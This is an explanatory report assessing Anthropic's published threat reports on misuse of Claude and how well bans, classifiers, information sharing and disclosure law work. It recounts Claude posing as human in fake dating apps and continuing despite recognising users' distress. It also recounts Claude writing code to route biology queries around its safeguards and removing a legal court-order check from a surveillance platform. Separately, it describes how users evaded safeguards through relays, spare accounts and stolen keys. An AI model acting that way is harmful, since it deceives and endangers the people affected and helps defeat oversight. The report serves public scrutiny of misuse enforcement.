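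In a fraud case from April 2026, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude posed as human users. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. No single exchange revealed the scheme, and the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but continued.

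In each of these cases the harm was easier to recognise from the project as a whole than from individual requests.

### Toxins and the limits of classifiers

Even someone who sees a whole biology project may not be able to tell whether it is dangerous, because the same research can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Botulinum toxin, for example, is a migraine treatment that several countries once tried to turn into a weapon. Such research is called dual-use.

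Anthropic described two researchers who used Claude to study toxins for state-supported programmes. One built a catalogue of venom molecules and software for optimising them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other drugs, but the catalogue also covered molecules that could cause paralysis. The other redesigned several toxins on a computer and wrote progress reports with Claude, telling it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague.

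Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work proceed, by design. Anthropic had built it to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were specialists working on new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 because the researchers were using Claude from places Anthropic does not serve. It did not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, so it is debatable whether its safeguards missed any misuse.

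The classifier performed better on the work Anthropic designed it to block. In May 2026 it stopped a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. That block led investigators to a platform that covertly gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. In another case, a bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with weaker models. Anthropic attributed the researcher's use of weaker models to the safeguards on its stronger ones, and judged that Claude had given limited help.

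Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that classifiers cannot be the only safeguard, because they cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It wants to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to approved users, and to retain enough data to detect misuse. The conclusion about classifiers is convincing, because software that reads only the question must treat two scientists alike if they send the same question for different reasons. More context can help, since the request for vague progress reports was a warning sign that would not have appeared in a single technical question. But identity checks cannot show what users will do with the results, and they would burden legitimate researchers.

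### Evidence and criticism from outside

Outside sources support parts of Anthropic's account. Anthropic pointed out that Microsoft had in July 2026 described one of the Russian hackers' techniques, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi. In 2023, a journalists' network had documented a surveillance company's product that closely matched one of Anthropic's cases.

Some evidence also supports Anthropic's claims about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week that Anthropic published its report. Such evidence makes it more likely that the operations were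 real, but doesn't show how many others Anthropic missed.

Cybersecurity researchers said that someone had used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The article gives no details of the theft and no reply from Anthropic. None of the four threat reports mentions Mexico, although they leave many victims unnamed. The case suggests that the reports do not cover all serious misuse, but it does not show whether Anthropic detected the theft before the researchers did.

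The same article quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, who argued that Anthropic had always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The threat reports address part of this criticism, because they cover extortion, fraud and surveillance that were already happening. They do not cover chatbot errors, since they are about deliberate misuse. Anthropic also gave ordinary fraud less attention over time, with four cases in a dedicated section in August 2025 and one in September 2026.

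Other critics questioned relying on companies to police themselves. Common Dreams quoted Greg Casar, a US congressman, as saying that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Anthropic also had commercial reasons to appear vigilant. WDBO noted that Anthropic published the September 2026 report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced a resignation over safety concerns. These pressures may have influenced which cases Anthropic chose to include, though its admissions about the Chinese and Yemeni accounts were unflattering.

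### Why the cases give no detection rate

The threat reports can't be used to calculate a detection rate, the share of all misusers that Anthropic found, because they describe only some of the people it found and don't show how many it missed. Suppose Anthropic stopped 20 serious operations. It could publish the same 20 case studies whether there were 25 operations in total, in which case it caught 80% of them, or 2,000, in which case it caught 1%.

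Anthropic selected the cases it published, so they are not a random sample even of the misuse it found. It chose the examples in its first report because they clearly illustrated new trends, and called them representative of broader patterns. In September 2026, it said that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. This selection could make Anthropic's monitoring look better than it is if the company leaves out embarrassing failures. It could also make the monitoring look worse, because Anthropic leaves out the many simple cases that automated systems stop at once.

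For the same reason, the seven influence operations that Anthropic found itself do not imply a detection rate of seven in nine. One way to estimate the rate is to collect operations that outsiders discovered independently and check how many Anthropic already knew about. Another is to have testers misuse Claude in realistic ways from ordinary accounts and count how often Anthropic notices.

The closest thing to a systematic count in the four reports is Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, and Anthropic did not say how many. The search could not include users whose links to those institutions Anthropic had failed to spot.

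## What happens after misuse is found?

Anthropic bans the accounts behind each case of misuse it confirms, and it says it shares what it learns with others "where appropriate". A banned user can often open another account. In several of the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, the people it banned returned or had spare accounts ready.

### The chikungunya platform

The clearest example began with the blocked grant application mentioned earlier. It concerned chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for weeks. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated even though its classifier had blocked all the related requests.

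Investigators traced the request to a platform that served scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations and reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store the content of exchanges. If Claude was likely to refuse a sensitive request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

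In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks relaying its traffic, and told the affected AI labs and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform again, using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

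After the bans, the developer changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and tested that the questions did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic's safeguards had therefore pushed some of the riskiest questions towards other companies, which reduces Claude's part in any harm but may not reduce the harm overall.

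It is unclear how serious the consequences were. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. He was concerned that a military institution was doing such work.

Zero data retention makes enforcement harder because investigators cannot later read what a user asked. Businesses have good reasons to want it, such as protecting medical records or trade secrets. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but finding patterns across many exchanges usually requires stored records. Anthropic did not name the partners through which the scientists kept reaching Claude, or say whether it had asked those partners to cut the platform off.

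### Spare accounts

Anthropic accused Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, of using two main pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, which was already set up. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that Alibaba was renting access from a service with several customers. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

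A much smaller operator in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to avoid Claude's usage limits and detection by Anthropic. The operator's program used Claude to write fake news in Bengali supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The fake news was meant for villagers with limited literacy, and the operator boasted that "no one knows the news is fake". The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories.

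If the work was spread evenly, each of the operator's 29 accounts handled only about 52 headlines and ten stories. In 2023 Anthropic told the UK government that it acted on violations according to rules and thresholds. Someone with 29 accounts can easily stay under a threshold that counts violations per account, unless Anthropic can tell that the accounts belong together. Anthropic eventually linked the accounts and banned them all. It expects the operator to try again and has built detection based on how the program behaved.

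Other AI companies have the same problem. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed a covert Russian influence operation that it called Stop News. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had banned another set of accounts producing content for the same operation, this time aimed at Africa and the UK.

Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids people from getting around a ban by using a different account. The rule gives Anthropic grounds for a second ban but doesn't help it recognise the person.

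The 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 may represent far fewer people, because some users return with new accounts after a ban. Alibaba alone accounted for thousands of bans.

### Stolen keys, resellers and false locations

Some attackers use Claude through customers' accounts instead of their own. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, relying entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. From one of these, a platform for managing political campaigns, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

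In another case, criminals took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic suspected the criminals belonged to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money. Anthropic stressed that nobody had broken into its own systems in these cases.

A stolen key is useful to an attacker because the requests appear to come from its owner, who also pays for them. Cancelling the key stops the attacker from using it, but it also interrupts a legitimate customer's service, and the attacker can still use other keys. The hacktivist switched between several. Anthropic advises customers to protect their keys as carefully as their most important passwords. Doing so may prevent more of this misuse than banning accounts.

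Resellers are difficult to deal with because one account may serve many people. Anthropic found an account that was passing requests to Claude for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The account had links to a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Banning a reseller's account cuts off all its customers at once, but each can go to another reseller.

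Some people behind these requests may not know they are using Claude. Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of secretly forwarding its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic had found a dangerous request among them and banned the account that sent it, the person who wrote the request could still have used Moonshot's service.

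Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so users there often route their traffic through other countries, and if banned they can do so again with a new account. Anthropic says its systems can now require proof of identity when they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It also tries to trace networks of accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

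Identity checks should make it harder for banned users to return. But they are weak against stolen keys, because the key's real owner would pass, and determined criminals can sometimes evade them. One group in the September 2026 report had got past automated identity checks on other companies' websites.

### Software that outlives the ban

Even if a ban keeps someone out permanently, it does not undo what they have already built. In Mali, a consultant who was probably working for the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. It monitored about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, collecting call records, text messages and voice calls. It could also recognise people by voice when they changed SIM cards and flag those who used encryption.

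Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. Claude removed the court-order check at the consultant's request from the part of the platform that wrote an intelligence file on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so the possible harm is serious.

Anthropic banned the consultant. But Claude had only helped design and write the software, which ran on the client's own computers with other AI models. Anthropic acknowledged that its action disrupted the development work but not the platform. It did not say how long the consultant had used Claude before the ban. For software like this, how early the misuse is detected matters more than how well the ban holds, because the client no longer needs Claude once the product works.

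### When enforcement worked

Some bans came early enough to limit harm. A French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. When Anthropic stopped the operation, it found little sign that real people were reading the articles. In June 2026 it banned an account used to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still being piloted, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets.

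Anthropic also uses each case to improve its detection. After a Russian propaganda case in the Central African Republic, for example, it built automated checks for similar behaviour. Attackers who return risk being recognised if they reuse equipment, code or habits, and replacing all of them takes time and money. The North Korean hackers in the 2024 case, for instance, had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to the group, as Anthropic explained in August 2025.

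Stronger safeguards can also discourage an attacker. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results. As with the chikungunya platform, some of the activity then moved elsewhere. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model because they judged the protections there to be weaker.

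These examples show that enforcement can stop or hinder particular operations, but not how often banned users return. Anthropic has not published what share of the people it bans for serious misuse come back, or how long it takes to find them again.

### Sharing with companies and governments

Claim 6 in the 2023 statement was about sharing information on violations "occurring on other platforms". One documented exchange fits that wording literally, except that Anthropic received the information. OpenAI noticed a banned user returning to its own service and passed on a tip, which led Anthropic to an account producing political posts in Kenya.

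The user had Claude write batches of 50 posts meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user also advertised shops this way. Anthropic removed the account and found that the posts had not reached any real audience. It might not have noticed such a small operation without a tip from OpenAI.

Anthropic has also shared information with others, mostly about misuse of Claude itself. The table shows what Anthropic disclosed about this sharing in some of its September 2026 cases.

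| Case | Who received information | Result of the sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dating apps | Apple, Google and unnamed AI labs | Not stated |
| Chikungunya platform | Affected AI labs and government authorities | Not stated |
| Suspected ShinyHunters members | Government authorities, industry partners and victims | Not stated |
| Iranian tracking of US naval forces | Government authorities | Not stated |
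| Profiling system for Iran and the Gulf | Partners who track commercial surveillance | Not stated |
| Malian surveillance platform | None mentioned | Not applicable |

The dating app case is the most specific example. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the identities the studio used to publish its apps and details of how it hid the apps' true nature from app store reviewers. Anthropic also informed the AI labs whose models the studio had used for tasks such as creating profile pictures. It did not report whether Apple or Google removed the apps, or whether anyone warned the at least 25,000 people who had talked to the fake profiles.

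In most other cases, Anthropic named no recipient and gave no date. Its descriptions of recipients can also vary. In its full August 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it had shared technical details of the data extortion campaign with "key partners", while in the shorter summary it wrote "relevant authorities". Both may be true, but readers cannot tell which government, if any, learned of the attacks, or how soon.

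Anthropic attaches a similar condition to its general promises. It said it had shared intelligence from the September 2026 cases "where appropriate", and in *Threat Intelligence*, a web page on how its investigators work, it promises to share "when relevant". Some discretion makes sense. Publicity could warn a suspect or expose a victim, and in several cases a government was misusing Claude, so some authorities should not receive such information. But Anthropic could still publish the number of cases it referred to authorities each year, the countries involved and the typical delay, while protecting individual investigations.

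Anthropic already does something like this for child abuse material, where it names the recipient and publishes regular totals. Its current policy also makes that commitment firmer by dropping the 2023 condition "where appropriate" and by covering situations where a child may be at imminent risk, as well as the material itself.

### Telling the public

The threat reports go well beyond claim 6, because they are public and deal mainly with Claude's own users. In September 2026 Anthropic also named several of the companies it held responsible. Even a small organisation with no private link to Anthropic can use the technical indicators Anthropic published.

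This openness has limits. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and some of the biological agents in its biology cases, partly to protect the scientists involved. Publication can also be slow. The September report disclosed accounts that Anthropic had banned in May and some operations it had stopped as early as the previous December. Indicators lose value during such delays because attackers can change their domains and addresses. Some defenders may have received them privately sooner, but outsiders can't check this without dates.

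### Confirmation from recipients

Few recipients have publicly confirmed that they received anything. The nearest example from another lab is in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), which reported OpenAI's confirmation that it had previously disrupted a group Anthropic had recently described in a threat report. This supports Anthropic's account of the group, but OpenAI could have made the match from the public report alone.

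Verizon, the American telecommunications company, included some of Anthropic's findings on 832 banned accounts in its annual study of data breaches, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). These findings described attackers' methods in general, rather than giving a warning that somebody could act on immediately.

The police have acted on at least one report from Anthropic. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who was facing a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. The charge does not prove that she would have hurt anyone. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two voluntary referrals to police within six weeks, one of them concerning a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

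Brinsa pointed out that Anthropic had published no threshold for either referral. The 2023 phrase "sufficiently concerning" also set no clear threshold. This omission matters more when the referral involves an individual's private conversation, because people who use Claude to talk about violent thoughts cannot know what would lead Anthropic to contact the police.

### What the law requires

Most of this sharing was voluntary. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that there is no single US federal law aimed at developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and no broad duty to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour. However, federal law requires online services to report child abuse material once they know about it.

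California's SB 53, a narrower law on AI incidents, took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury. Such incidents include cases where loss of control of a model causes death or injury, or where a "catastrophic risk" materialises. The California State Assembly, in its analysis of the bill, described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

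Another law firm's summary, Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, gives "malicious misuse" as an example of a reportable incident, but only misuse with extreme results is reportable. Anthropic did not describe harm on that scale in any of its published cases, so it probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the Malian platform, the data extortion or the return of the chikungunya operator.

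The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. It defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or violations of fundamental rights. That could cover some misuse well below California's threshold, but providers do not have to tell the public.

California's reports are not public either. They go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. According to Sidley's copy of the law, members of the public can submit reports through the same office, so an outside researcher who discovered a catastrophe could report it directly instead of relying on the developer. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary, but Fisher Phillips notes it will be anonymised, so readers may not be able to tell which incidents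 involved Claude.
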